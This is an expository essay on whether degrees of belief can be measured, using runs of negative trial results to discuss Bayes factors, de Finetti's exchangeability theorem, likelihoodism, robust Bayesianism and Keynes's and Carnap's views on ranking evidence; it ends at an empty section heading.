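# Can degrees of belief be measured when every trial has come out negative?

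## A run of negative results and what it means to measure belief

A degree of belief is how strongly someone holds a claim to be true. Statisticians and many philosophers write it as a number between 0 and 1. There is an old dispute about whether such numbers measure something real or add a precision that the beliefs lack. Most of the issues in this dispute arise in a simple case, when someone looks for a thing repeatedly and never finds it.

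Call each attempt a trial. A trial might be a ball drawn from an urn, a blood sample tested for a rare infection, or a net lowered into a lake where somebody once reported a strange fish. The result is positive if the thing turns up and negative if it does not. A series of n trials without a single positive result is an all-negative run. Take three such runs, of 10, 100 and 1,000 trials, and write θ for the rate, the unknown chance that a single trial gives a positive result. On this evidence a person might believe any of the following:

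- the next trial will be negative ("next", for short);
- the next m trials will all be negative, where m is some chosen number such as 50;
- the rate is below some small number a, such as one in a hundred;
- no future trial will be positive ("never").

Some of these claims can be ranked by confidence without using numbers. If "never" is true, the next 50 trials are negative, and if those are negative, so is the next one. Under a widely accepted norm, which the textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* presents as Comparative Entailment, a rational person is at least as confident in a claim as in anything that entails it. So, whatever the length of the run, they should be at least as confident in "next" as in the claim about 50 trials, and at least as confident in that claim as in "never". The claim about the rate is harder to place, because a rate of one in a thousand is well below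 one in a hundred but makes a positive result almost certain over ten thousand further trials.

"Never" is also a universal generalisation, a claim about all instances. The philosopher Karl Popper built an account of science on the fact that a single counterexample refutes such a claim, while no number of confirming instances verifies it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* illustrates this with "All metals conduct electricity". However many samples conduct, the next piece of metal could fail to. Likewise, an all-negative run cannot verify "never", because the next trial could come out positive.

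### Three ways to state the support

Most people agree that 1,000 negative results support "it is rare" more than 10 do. This is a comparative claim in the terms of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who divided concepts into classificatory, comparative and quantitative ones in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Calling the air in a room warm classifies it, calling one room warmer than another compares them, and giving the temperature quantifies the warmth.

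Carnap applied the same division to confirmation, the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis. Kaneko (2012), in *Carnap’s Thought on Inductive Logic*, sets out the three sentence forms, and the running example fills them easily:

- Classificatory: a run of 1,000 negative results confirms that the rate is below one in a hundred.
- Comparative: a run of 1,000 confirms this more strongly than a run of 10 does.
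- Quantitative: on a run of 1,000, the degree of confirmation of this claim is 0.99.

The comparative form has four places, a hypothesis and a body of evidence on each side of the comparison. It can therefore compare confidence in the same claim after different runs, as in the sentence above, or confidence in different claims after the same run, as when someone is more confident in "next" than in "never" after 100 trials.

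Carnap saw the three forms as stages in refining a concept, with the number as the last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he also thought a rational reconstruction should place personal belief on a numerical scale. Many later writers go further, starting from numerical degrees of confirmation and deriving the comparison from them. One can instead start from comparative confidence, the relation of being at least as confident in one claim as in another, and ask what numbers, if any, can represent it.

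A ranking of degrees of belief leaves out how far apart they are. *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* gives the example of a job applicant who has one offer and hopes for a better one. A friend at the preferred university reports that there are two candidates and that the applicant is more likely to get the post. The applicant now wants to know how much more likely, because a 51 to 49 split would hardly justify turning down the first offer. Similarly, "more confident after 1,000 trials than after 10" fits both a person whose confidence barely moved and a person who went from doubt to near certainty.

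The same chapter concedes that using numbers has its own drawback. Any two claims with numbers can be ranked, even if the person cannot rank them. Someone may be more confident that the climate has warmed than that it has not, and more confident that a party will lose an election than that it will win, yet have no view on whether the warming or the defeat is more likely. Assigning numbers to all four claims would attribute to the person a view they do not have.

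### From prior to posterior

The standard numerical treatment of belief is Bayesian epistemology, which represents a degree of belief as a credence, a number from 0 to 1. Credences obey the rules of probability. A person's credence before taking the evidence into account is the prior, and the credence afterwards is the posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes how to get from one to the other. The person sets the credence of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. This preserves ratios, so if one surviving possibility was twice as credible as another before the evidence, it still is afterwards.

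For two rival hypotheses A and B and evidence E, this gives Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

Here P(A | E) is the credence in A given E. The left-hand side is the posterior odds, and the last factor is the prior odds. The middle factor, the Bayes factor, is how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other.

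A small calculation illustrates this, assuming that only two rates are possible, θ = 0 and θ = 0.01. If θ = 0, an all-negative run is certain. If θ = 0.01, each trial has a 0.99 chance of coming out negative, so a run of n negatives has probability 0.99ⁿ. The Bayes factor in favour of θ = 0 is therefore 1/0.99ⁿ. The last two columns give the posterior credence in θ = 0 for two people, one who began with a credence of 0.5 in it and one who began with 0.01.

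| Length of run | Probability of the run if θ = 0.01 | Bayes factor for θ = 0 | Posterior from a prior of 0.5 | Posterior from a prior of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 1.11 | 0.525 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 2.73 | 0.732 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | about 23,200 | 0.99996 | 0.996 |

Both people rank the three runs in the same order, and both would use the same Bayes factors. After 100 trials, though, one thinks it fairly likely that the thing is never there to find, and the other thinks this very unlikely. They nearly agree on "next". The first person's credence that trial 101 will be negative is 0.997, and the second's is 0.990. How much the prior matters depends heavily on which of the four claims is being assessed.

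The calculation also overstates the evidence, because it considers only one alternative to θ = 0. Against a rate of one in a thousand, the same run of 1,000 trials gives a Bayes factor of only 2.7 in favor of θ = 0. However long the run, some nonzero rates are small enough to make it unsurprising.

### When order makes no difference

The rules of probability and updating do not by themselves guarantee that a long run of negative results raises anyone's confidence that the next result will be negative too. The encyclopedia's entry on Bayesian epistemology gives the example of observing one hundred ravens, all of them black. Depending on the prior, the credence that the next raven will be black may go up, stay the same or go down. It stays the same if, for example, the prior treats the observations as independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on any other. Fortini and Petrone (2024)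 point out in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that a person who assumes independence can learn nothing from the past about the future.

The usual replacement is a weaker assumption, that the trials are exchangeable. Trials are exchangeable for a person when their order makes no difference to that person's credences. If one of three trials is positive, the person finds it equally credible that it came first, second or third. Exchangeability is a judgment about information, and it can be wrong. If the nets improve over the years, late failures to catch the fish count for more than early ones, and the trials are not exchangeable.

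Bruno de Finetti, the Italian statistician who held that probability is just coherent personal belief, proved a theorem about exchangeable credences. If a person's credences about a series of trials are exchangeable, and the series could go on without end, they match the credences of someone who thinks that a fixed but unknown rate θ of positive results governs all the trials and that the trials are independent given θ. Exactly one prior over θ produces this match. The person's credence in an all-negative run of n trials is then the average of (1 − θ) to the power n, weighted by that prior.

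After the run, the posterior over θ determines the credence in all four claims. The credence that the next trial will be negative is the average of 1 − θ, and the credence that the next m trials will all be negative is the average of (1 − θ) to the power m. The credence that the rate is below a is the weight on rates below a. If the trials continue forever, the credence that none will ever be positive is the weight on exactly θ = 0, since any rate above zero makes a positive result certain in the long run.

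The theorem does not require θ to have been chosen at random. Fortini and Petrone use the example of an urn with balls of two colours, whose make-up is fixed but unknown. The prior describes what the person drawing the balls knows about that make-up. De Finetti could even do without a physical rate, because the theorem also implies credence 1 that the proportion of positive results converges to a limit, and that limit can serve as θ.

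The condition that the series could go on without end is necessary. Suppose an urn holds twenty balls, exactly one of them white, and we draw without replacement. The white ball is equally likely to come up on any draw, so order makes no difference here either. But after ten black balls, the chance that the next is white has risen from one in twenty to one in ten, which no prior over a fixed rate can produce.

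### Hardness and length

Physical measurement offers a model for what it means to measure belief. In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years considering whether human sensations, such as the loudness of a tone, could be measured, and failed to agree. One member held that numerical laws of sensation were meaningless until someone defined what it meant to add sensations. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of scale, and that the useful question is which changes to the numbers leave a given scale intact.

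Stevens's example of an ordinal scale, one that only ranks things, is the hardness of minerals. The Mohs scale gives talc the number 1 and diamond the number 10, based on which minerals scratch which. Squaring all the numbers would give 1 and 100 and would record the scratch tests equally well, so the scale doesn't show that diamond is ten times as hard as talc. Length has a ratio scale, on which the only change allowed is to multiply every number by the same constant, as in switching from feet to metres. A rod twice as long as another in feet is therefore also twice as long in metres.

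Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, compare two sentences. The first, that Stendhal weighed 1.42 times as much as Jane Austen on a certain day, has a clear meaning without mentioning kilograms or pounds. The second, that today's maximum temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's, has no clear meaning until someone names the scale, because Fahrenheit and centigrade put their zeros in different places.

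The scale on which a property can be measured depends on the method of comparison as well as the property. Scratch tests can only rank materials by hardness, while other tests, such as those of Brinell and Vickers, allow ratio scales, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. So belief may have a finer structure even though people usually report only which of two claims they find likelier.

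### Three meanings of "quantified"

The question of whether degrees of belief can be quantified combines three questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

A representation is an assignment of numbers that preserves the ranking, and Suppes and Zinnes treat its existence as the first problem for any theory of measurement. For a finite list of ranked claims, anyone can produce one by numbering the claims from bottom to top, and Suppes and Zinnes remark that merely exhibiting some matching system of numbers is of no great consequence. A Bayesian needs a representation by probabilities, in which certainty gets 1 and the credences of incompatible claims add up. Not every ranking has one. For example, no probabilities fit if someone is more confident that every future trial will be negative than that the next one will be. The axioms a ranking must satisfy to have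 a probability representation are a subject in themselves.

Even when probabilities fit a person's comparisons, so many may fit that "twice as confident" has no meaning. Suppose that after 100 trials a person judges "never" likelier than its denial and makes no other comparison. A credence of 0.51 in "never" preserves this ranking, and so does 0.99. On the first the person is barely more confident in "never" than in its denial, and on the second 99 times as confident. The scratch test for hardness has the same limit, since it ranks minerals without showing how many times harder one is than another. Further comparisons, such as with the roll of a die, can narrow the range. If the same person is exactly as confident in "never" as in a fair die's not showing a six, and treats the six faces as equally likely, the credence has to be five sixths.

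Measuring people's credences accurately would not settle whether the evidence singles out one number. A test could accurately find that one person's credence in θ = 0 after 100 trials is 0.73 and another's is 0.03. Subjective Bayesians see nothing to correct in this, since they allow any prior that obeys the rules of coherence. Objective Bayesians also require priors to be free from bias, which usually means spreading credence evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Spreading it evenly over all rates gives Laplace's rule for the next trial. Carnap at first hoped that the logical form of the sentences would fix the prior. Most philosophers now think that this cannot work, partly because it assigns quite unreasonable priors in particular cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) explains. Carnap's 1952 system already had a free parameter,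 λ, which sets how heavily the logical starting point weighs against the observed results. Two people who choose different values of λ will reach different credences from the same 1,000 negative trials.

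## Comparisons on which every prior agrees

People who choose different priors will still agree on some comparisons. They need only regard the trials as exchangeable and as part of a series that could continue without end. By de Finetti's theorem, each of them then has a prior over the rate θ, and the two results below hold whatever that prior is.

### Low rates against high rates

For any dividing line a, say one in a hundred, another negative result never lowers the odds that the rate is at most a rather than above a.

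1. At a rate θ, the chance of a negative result is 1 − θ. For every rate in the low group this is at least 1 − a, and for every rate in the high group it is less than 1 − a.
2. Supposing that the rate is in the low group, a person's credence that the next trial will be negative is a weighted average of these chances. An average cannot fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so this one is at least 1 − a, whatever the weights. The matching average for the high group is below 1 − a.
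3. By Bayes' theorem in its odds form, a negative result multiplies the odds of the low group by the low group's average divided by the high group's average. That factor is greater than 1.

The prior determines only the weights in step 2, and the conclusion doesn't depend on them. So for anyone with some credence in both groups, each negative result raises the odds of the low group. Setting a = 0 compares "never" with "sometimes", the claim that the rate is above zero.

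For example, suppose a person finds rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 equally credible and rules out all others. The odds that the rate is at most 0.1 start at 2 to 1, then rise to 3.8 to 1 after one negative result and 7.2 to 1 after two. The general result covers only groups that contain every rate below some cutoff. Credence in a rate of exactly 0.1 rises from 0.333 to 0.393 over the first two trials, mainly because credence in 0.5 falls. It is down to 0.382 by the fourth trial and almost zero after 100, because a rate of 0 fits a long run of negatives much better.

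### The next trial

A further negative result also never lowers the credence that the next trial will be negative. Write Mₙ for the average of (1 − θ)ⁿ under the prior, which is the person's initial credence in a run of n negatives. After n negatives, the credence that the next trial will be negative is Mₙ₊₁ / Mₙ. After one more negative it is Mₙ₊₂ / Mₙ₊₁. For the credence never to fall, we need

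Mₙ × Mₙ₊₂ ≥ (Mₙ₊₁)².

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of X² times the average of Y² is at least the square of the average of XY. Setting X = (1 − θ)^(n/2) and Y = (1 − θ)^(n/2 + 1) gives the line above, since X² = (1 − θ)ⁿ, Y² = (1 − θ)ⁿ⁺² and XY = (1 − θ)ⁿ⁺¹.

The rise equals the variance of θ in the current posterior divided by the current credence in a negative result. Someone whose credence is spread over many rates therefore learns a good deal from one trial, while someone certain of a single rate learns nothing. The credence that the next m trials will all be negative cannot fall either, because it is a product of m credences, each in one more negative result given those before it, and none of these can fall. So none of the four claims about the running example loses credence as an all-negative run gets longer, provided the trials are of one kind and the test can detect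 its target.

Carnap called the general form of this result instantial relevance. According to de Cooman, De Bock and Diniz (2015), in *Coherent Predictive Inference under Exchangeability with Imprecise Probabilities*, he made it an axiom to express the idea that people should learn from experience when they predict. Haim Gaifman showed in 1971 that exchangeability already implies it. In Hill and Paris's statement of the principle (*The Counterpart Principle of Analogical Support by Structural Similarity*, 2013), the earlier record can be anything. Even after 60 negatives and 40 positives, one more negative does not lower the credence that the next trial will be negative.

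Hill and Paris add that they know of no elementary proof of this elementary statement. For trials with two outcomes there is at least a short one, which also shows why the series has to be endless. Take N of the trials still to come and count the negatives among them. Let p be the credence that a trial will be negative. The variance of the count is the sum of N terms equal to v = p(1 − p), one for each trial, and N(N − 1) terms equal to c = P(both negative) − p², one for each ordered pair of trials. Since a variance cannot be less than zero, c cannot be less than −v/(N − 1). If N can be as large as we like, c cannot be less than zero, so a negative result on one trial does not lower the credence in a negative on another.

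With a limited number of trials, c can be negative. In the urn with twenty balls, one of them white, p is 0.95 and v is 0.0475. The probability of two black balls is 0.9, so c is −0.0025, which equals −v/19. The effect shrinks as the urn grows. With one white ball in ten thousand, ten black draws raise the chance of white only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,990. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) cites a general bound by Diaconis and Freedman. If a series of k exchangeable trials can be extended to n, the credences about the k trials differ by at most 4k/n from those that some prior over a fixed rate would give.

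The comparison of low and high groups holds even for a small urn if we take it to be about the number of white balls at the start. However many black balls have been drawn, the next ball is more likely to be black if the urn started with fewer white ones.

Instantial relevance also depends on how much of the result a person takes into account. Paris and Vencovská (2018), in *Six Problems in Pure Inductive Logic*, report that under some exchangeable priors, seeing a specific kind of negative result may not support the claim that the next trial will be negative in some way or other. Suppose a person gives equal credence to two kinds of lake. In one kind, every net comes up empty. In the other, half the nets hold perch and half hold the strange fish. Before any trial, the credence that a net will come up without the strange fish is 0.75. A net of perch is a negative result, but it shows that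 the lake is of the second kind, so the credence that the next net will be negative drops to 0.5. If the person had been told only that the result was negative, the credence would have risen.

So far, "every prior" has meant every prior that treats the trials as exchangeable, and people disagree about whether rationality requires this. Carnap required it of any adequate measure of confirmation, at least where nothing is known that distinguishes the individuals. He thought that without it, a theory covering all the measures that give every possibility some credence would be very weak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician W. E. Johnson had introduced the same requirement in 1924 as the "permutation postulate". *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) explains that de Finetti saw exchangeability as an inductive assumption that a person makes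 about some trials and not others, rather than as a postulate of rationality.

### How much a run supports "never"

People who agree that each negative result supports "never" can disagree widely about how strongly. After n negative results, the Bayes factor for "never" against "sometimes" is 1 divided by the average of (1 − θ)ⁿ over the rates θ above zero. That average depends on how a person spreads credence among those rates.

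If all rates are equally likely, the average probability of n negative trials is 1/(n + 1) and the Bayes factor is n + 1. The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane worked this out in 1932, in a paper that Wagenmakers and his co-authors say contained the first Bayes factor. They also give a formula for priors that lean towards low rates. A prior with parameter α has an average rate of 1/(α + 1) and gives a Bayes factor of n/α + 1. At α = 1 all rates are equally likely. The table compares three of these priors with the single rival rate of one in a hundred from the earlier calculation.

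| Length of run | All rates equally likely (α = 1) | Average rate 1 in 11 (α = 10) | Average rate 1 in 101 (α = 100) | Single rate of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 101 | 11 | 2 | 2.73 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 101 | 11 | about 23,200 |

Depending on the prior, the Bayes factor in favor of a zero rate can be anything from just above 1 upward. For someone who thinks the rate is either zero or one in a million, 1,000 negatives give a factor of 1.001. If the alternative to zero is instead 0.9, ten negatives give a factor of ten billion.

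The last two columns have nearly the same average rate and begin almost together, but by 1,000 trials they differ by a factor of about 2,000. Each negative result multiplies the Bayes factor by 1 over the credence in that result given that "sometimes" is true. Against a single rate of 0.01, this credence is always 0.99, so every trial multiplies the factor by about 1.01. Against a spread of rates, the credence rises with each negative result, for the reason given in the proof about the next trial. Early negatives count heavily against the high rates, leaving mostly low rates, which make another negative almost as likely as a rate of zero does. When all rates are equally likely, the first trial doubles the factor, the hundredth multiplies it by 1.01 and the thousandth by 1.001.

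A person's prior affects the result through the odds it assigns between "never" and "sometimes" and through how it spreads credence within "sometimes". Reporting a Bayes factor instead of a posterior removes only the dependence on the odds. Two people who both start at even odds can still disagree about whether 100 negatives double the odds on "never" or multiply them by a hundred.

### The law of likelihood

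One response is to compare only single rates, where no spread comes in. This is the approach of likelihoodists, who think that the evidence bears on hypotheses only through the probability that each hypothesis gives to it. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020), in *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism*, distinguish three versions of what people call the law of likelihood. Here they are, applied to the rates 0 and 0.01:

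- Weak law: evidence favours one rate over another if and only if it is more probable at the favoured rate. A run of 10 negatives favours 0 over 0.01, since 1 is more than 0.904.
- Strong law: one body of evidence supports a rate over its rival more than another body does if and only if its likelihood ratio, which for single rates is the same as the Bayes factor, is higher. A run of 100 supports 0 over 0.01 more than a run of 10 does, since 2.73 is more than 1.11.
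- Numerical law: the ratio itself measures the degree of support. The statistician Richard Royall called a ratio of 8 "pretty strong evidence". Three negatives reach it against a rate of one half, and against a rate of one in a hundred it takes 207.

They separate these comparisons from the likelihood principle, which concerns only when two results are equivalent as evidence. Under the principle, two results are equivalent if the probability of one is a constant multiple of the other's at every rate.

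Supporters of the law of likelihood see it as an objective standard, free of personal priors. The draft paper *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* notes that the philosopher Elliott Sober sees the law used in Darwin's case for common ancestry and in Eddington's use of the 1919 eclipse to test Einstein's theory. The paper also questions the law's claim to objectivity, because people sometimes disagree about likelihoods and sometimes share priors that encode historical data. There is little room to disagree about likelihoods when trials have a fixed rate. But the law compares hypotheses that each specify a single rate, and the hypothesis "sometimes" covers a range of rates. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf describe extending the law to such hypotheses as controversial.

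### Support as agreement among priors

Mayo-Wilson and Saraf's view, robust Bayesianism, is that evidence for a hypothesis is what makes everyone with a permissible prior more confident in it. Their definition compares two bodies of evidence, E and F, and two incompatible hypotheses, H₁ and H₂. E supports H₁ over H₂ at least as much as F does if, on every permissible prior, the posterior in H₁ is at least as high after E as after F, supposing that one of the two hypotheses is true. E favours H₁ over H₂ if it supports H₁ over H₂ at least as much as having no evidence does.

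Which priors are permissible depends on the setting. In a courtroom, for example, the rules may oblige people to begin with a high credence in innocence. If every prior is permissible, there is a simple test that uses only likelihoods. E supports H₁ over H₂ at least as much as F does when, for each rate θ₁ in H₁ and each rate θ₂ in H₂,

P(E | θ₁) × P(F | θ₂) ≥ P(E | θ₂) × P(F | θ₁).

A further condition covers rates at which the evidence is impossible. Here it matters only for a rate of exactly 1, which one negative result refutes. Let E be n + 1 negatives and F be n negatives. Cancelling the common factors leaves 1 − θ₁ ≥ 1 − θ₂, which is true whenever θ₁ is the lower rate. This is the same result as the one about low and high groups.

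When each of the two hypotheses specifies a single rate, the test only compares likelihood ratios, so the strong law follows from robust Bayesianism if every prior is allowed. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf suggest that the law may seem right only because it follows in this way, and that the underlying idea is that evidence should change everyone's beliefs.

The agreement about all-negative runs is unusual. If a coin lands heads eight times in ten, that is evidence on many priors, but not all, that the coin favours heads over tails. Someone who is nearly certain that the coin lands heads almost every time will be surprised by the two tails, which roughly double their credence that the coin is fair or favours tails, to about 1 in 10¹⁶. So if all priors of this standard family are permissible, the result favours neither hypothesis. Ten heads out of ten would not have this effect on anyone, because the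 probability of ten heads always rises with the chance of heads.

### Comparisons without likelihoods in numbers

The results so far apply to people with numerical credences, even where the conclusions are comparative. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf also ask which results still hold if people can make only comparisons such as "A, given B, is at least as likely as C, given D". They think much good science was done this way. In 1610 Galileo saw four objects that moved along with Jupiter. He could not estimate how often four unrelated objects would appear where he saw them, but he could reasonably think his observations more likely if the objects orbited the planet. Similarly, a fisherman who cannot say how often a net misses a fish can be sure that an empty net is more likely if the fish is rarer.

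Any ranking that comes from probabilities obeys their axioms for such comparisons, but a ranking can also obey the axioms without matching any probabilities. In *A Qualitative Generalization of Birnbaum's Theorem*, Mayo-Wilson counts it as an advantage that people can satisfy the axioms without being logically omniscient.

The weak law still holds in this setting. If a result is more likely at one rate than at another, everyone whose comparisons obey the axioms becomes more confident in the first rate relative to the second. The same goes for finite groups of rates if the result is at least as likely at every rate in one group as at every rate in the other. The proof follows the steps for low and high rates, but replaces the fact that an average lies within the range of its numbers with the rule that a result's likelihood, given that one of two hypotheses holds, lies between its likelihoods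 given each. Because a run of 1,000 contains a run of 10, comparing the two requires only this law, applied once for each extra trial. So the ranking most people start with doesn't depend on numerical probabilities.

The strong law has no such counterpart, because the order of the likelihoods does not determine the order of their ratios. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf show this with two urns and draws of red and white balls. Suppose the first urn gives red with probability 2/200 and white with 1/200, and the second gives red with 20/200 and white with 9/200. White is then better evidence for the first urn than red is, since 1/9 is more than 2/20. If the second urn instead gives white with probability 11/200, red is the better evidence, even though the four probabilities are still in the same order. The numerical law has no counterpart either, because it is about a number.

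The likelihood principle does carry over, though its "constant multiple" must be replaced by an equivalent condition that needs no multiplication. Under suitable conditions, then, a researcher's reason for stopping makes no difference to the evidence. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf imagine a drug trial in which two of 100 patients die, the second being the last patient. The trial may have been planned for 100 patients or planned to stop at the second death. On their theory, the data provide the same evidence in both cases, even without numerical credences. In a standard significance test against a known survival rate of 94%, however, the result is significant at the usual 0.05 level under the plan to stop at two deaths but just misses significance under the plan for 100 patients.

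Comparisons alone also fail to settle what a person should believe after the evidence. Consider one negative trial and two people, both slightly or strongly inclined towards the higher of two possible rates:

- One thinks the rate is 0.01 or 0.99, and has credence 0.49 in the lower rate. After the trial this becomes 0.99.
- The other thinks it is 0.49 or 0.51, and has credence 0.01 in the lower rate. After the trial this is still about 0.01.

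Before the trial, both found the higher rate more credible, and both considered a negative result more likely at the lower rate. Afterwards they ranked the two rates in opposite orders, even though their earlier comparisons were identical in form.

### Why support has no single number

Even with numerical credences restored, the robust Bayesian definition does not in general allow a single number, the same for everybody, for how strongly a run supports a hypothesis. Such numbers would rank any two pieces of evidence, but some pairs cannot be ranked because permissible priors disagree about which supports the hypothesis more.

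One hypothesis is that the rate of positive results is about one in four, say exactly 0.25. The other is that it is near zero or near one, say 0.01 or 0.99. A negative result has probability 0.75 under the first hypothesis. Under the second, it has probability 0.99 if the rate is 0.01, and 0.01 if the rate is 0.99. Three people each start with credence 0.5 in the first hypothesis and differ only in how they divide the other 0.5 between the two extreme rates.

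| Negatives so far | All of the other half on 0.01 | Split equally between 0.01 and 0.99 | All of the other half on 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.53 | more than 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.11 | more than 0.999 |

Each negative result lowers confidence in "about one in four" for the person whose alternative is a near-zero rate, and raises it for the person whose alternative is a near-certain positive. The confidence of the person in the middle rises after the first trial and falls after each later one. The three disagree about whether even one negative result is better for the hypothesis than none, so no number can represent a ranking common to all of them.

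The verdict depends on which priors are allowed. If background knowledge rules out a rate near one, as it would for a rare infection, only the left-hand column remains and every negative result counts against "about one in four". De Cooman and his co-authors likewise work with sets of priors, and leave a question undecided when the priors in the set disagree. They think a theory should let someone who has learned little start out undecided about many things and become more decisive as results come in.

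For a claim such as "the rate is at most one in ten", every prior ranks all-negative runs by length. The length of the run could therefore serve as a measure of support, but so could its square, because only the order is fixed, as on the Mohs scale of hardness. The priors no longer agree even on the order once runs with a positive result are included. If a person thinks that the rate is either 0.01 or 0.2, 10 negatives multiply the odds of the low rate by about 8, and 100 trials with one positive multiply them by tens of millions. If the person thinks that it is either one in a million or 0.11, the 10 negatives multiply the odds of the low rate by about 3, while the 100 trials slightly reduce them.

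## Cases where negative results cannot be ranked or the ranking reverses

A run of 1,000 empty nets contains a run of 10, so people can rank the two without numbers. Real searches often differ in more than length. Suppose one crew lowers 100 nets at one spot, and another lowers 10 nets, each in a different part of the lake. Neither run contains the other, and it is not obvious which should make a person more confident that the strange fish is absent.

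### Number against variety

The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that some generalisations cannot be ranked by probability. In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) accepts that a generalisation based on three experiments under varied conditions is more trustworthy than one based on two, but he sees no principle for putting a number on the increase. He then describes three sets of experiments, each meant to establish a generalisation. One set has the most experiments, another varies the irrelevant conditions more carefully, and the third is meant to establish a generalisation that is wider in scope. Keynes writes of the probabilities of the three generalisations, each judged on its own evidence, that "there is neither equality nor inequality between them".

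On the lake, the crew with 100 nets has more negative results, but the crew with 10 has more varied ones. A third crew might be testing the wider claim that the fish lives in no lake in the district. That claim entails the claim about the one lake, so if all three crews had the same evidence, the claim about the one lake would rank at least as high. When their evidence differs, entailment doesn't determine which claim ranks higher.

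Keynes's verdict follows from what he meant by "more probable". For him, one probability is greater than another if it lies between the other and certainty. But several separate paths may lead from impossibility to certainty, and two probabilities on different paths have no order. He compares this with similarity. A book bound in red morocco leather resembles one in blue morocco in material and one in red calf in colour. Both are more like the red morocco book than a book in blue calf is, yet there may be no fact about which of the two is more like it. He allows comparison when the conclusion is the same and one body of evidence consists of the other plus a favourable fact, so a longer all-negative run can be ranked above a shorter one of the same kind.

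Keynes argued that new evidence gives people a new probability and no further knowledge of the old one. He therefore rejected the view that every probability has a place in a single order and people just don't know where. He was also unimpressed that underwriters will quote a price on almost any risk. When the ship *Waratah* disappeared in South African waters, the reinsurance rate rose as time passed without news, fell when search ships set out, and rose again when somebody found nameless wreckage. Keynes accepted that news could push the rate up or down, but he thought the quotations, such as 75, 83 and 78 per cent, were largely caprice.

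Harold Jeffreys rejected Keynes's partial ordering of probabilities. His *Theory of Probability* (1939) starts from the axiom that any two probabilities on given evidence can be compared. In a later preface, he added that Keynes had withdrawn the partial ordering in a biographical essay on the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

### Choosing a prior to settle the order

In 1939 the philosopher Ernest Nagel used the same difficulty to argue against numerical degrees of confirmation. He argued that support for a theory depends on the number of positive instances, their kinds, and how many there are of each kind. Such evidence, he argued, cannot in general be ranked from weak to strong, and without a ranking its support cannot be given a number. His example had nine possible bodies of evidence, all favourable, drawn from two kinds of specimen. The smallest had 50 specimens, all of one kind, and the largest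 had 198 of one kind and 2 of the other.

In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), Carnap agrees with Nagel that a measure must take account of variety, but claims that his measure, c*, does so. He reports a theorem that c* for a law rises more if the new instances are more numerous, come from more kinds, or are spread more evenly among the kinds. A physicist with one experiment left should therefore use a kind of specimen that nobody has tried. Under some assumptions about the law, Carnap ranks all nine of Nagel's cases. A sample of 100 split evenly between two kinds gives a c* more than four times as high as a sample of 200 split 198 to 2. In *Variety and analogy in confirmation theory* (1963), Achinstein disputes Carnap's claim and offers a proof that no measure meeting Carnap's own requirements can take account of variety.

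Any Bayesian can rank the two crews' results by specifying a prior that covers how the trials differ. Suppose the lake has ten zones. If the fish is present, it may stay in one zone, with each zone equally likely, or it may roam. The table gives the Bayes factor in favour of "absent" for three fishermen who differ only in how they think a present fish behaves.

| If the fish is in the lake | 100 empty nets in one zone | 10 empty nets, one in each zone |
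|---|---|---|
| It keeps to one zone, where a net catches it half the time | 1.11 | 2 |
| It keeps to one zone, where a net catches it one time in 20 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| It roams everywhere, and any net catches it one time in 20 | 169 | 1.67 |

The first fisherman finds the ten varied nets more convincing, and the other two prefer the hundred. In the first two rows, no number of nets in one zone can raise the factor above 1/0.9, because nine zones in ten remain unsearched. Each fisherman ranks the two results definitely, but his ranking depends on his opinion of the fish. If all three opinions are permissible, the robust Bayesian view from the previous section leaves the results unranked, as Keynes does. A biologist might rule out a row or two, but Keynes would count the biologist's knowledge as further evidence, which changes the question.

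Carnap's paper also gives a way to compare confirmation without choosing a measure. Leaving aside two trivial cases, a hypothesis h on evidence e is at least as well confirmed as h′ on e′, according to every measure that gives each possible state of the world some weight, exactly when e′ and h′ together entail both e and h, and e entails that at least one of h and e′ is true. Let both hypotheses be that no trial in the whole series is ever positive, let e be 1,000 negatives and let e′ be the first 10 of them. The condition holds, so the longer run ranks at least as high. It fails for the two crews, because 100 empty nets in one zone do not entail that the nets in the other zones were empty. Some measures therefore rank the first crew's evidence higher and others the second's, and c* gives only one of these possible orders.

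Keynes also held that more instances strengthen a generalisation only by adding differences between them. The philosopher C. D. Broad (1944), discussing the logician G. H. von Wright's attempt to refute the argument for this claim, wrote that he had never been able to see any force in the argument. The last row of the table gives one reason to doubt the claim. If any single net can miss the fish by luck, repeating the same trial is informative even when nothing else changes. Darlington (1959), in *On the Confirmation of Laws*, cites a middle position from a 1934 textbook by Morris Cohen and Nagel, who thought that large numbers of repetitions matter only for generalisations relatively isolated from the rest of our knowledge.

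### A test that may be stuck

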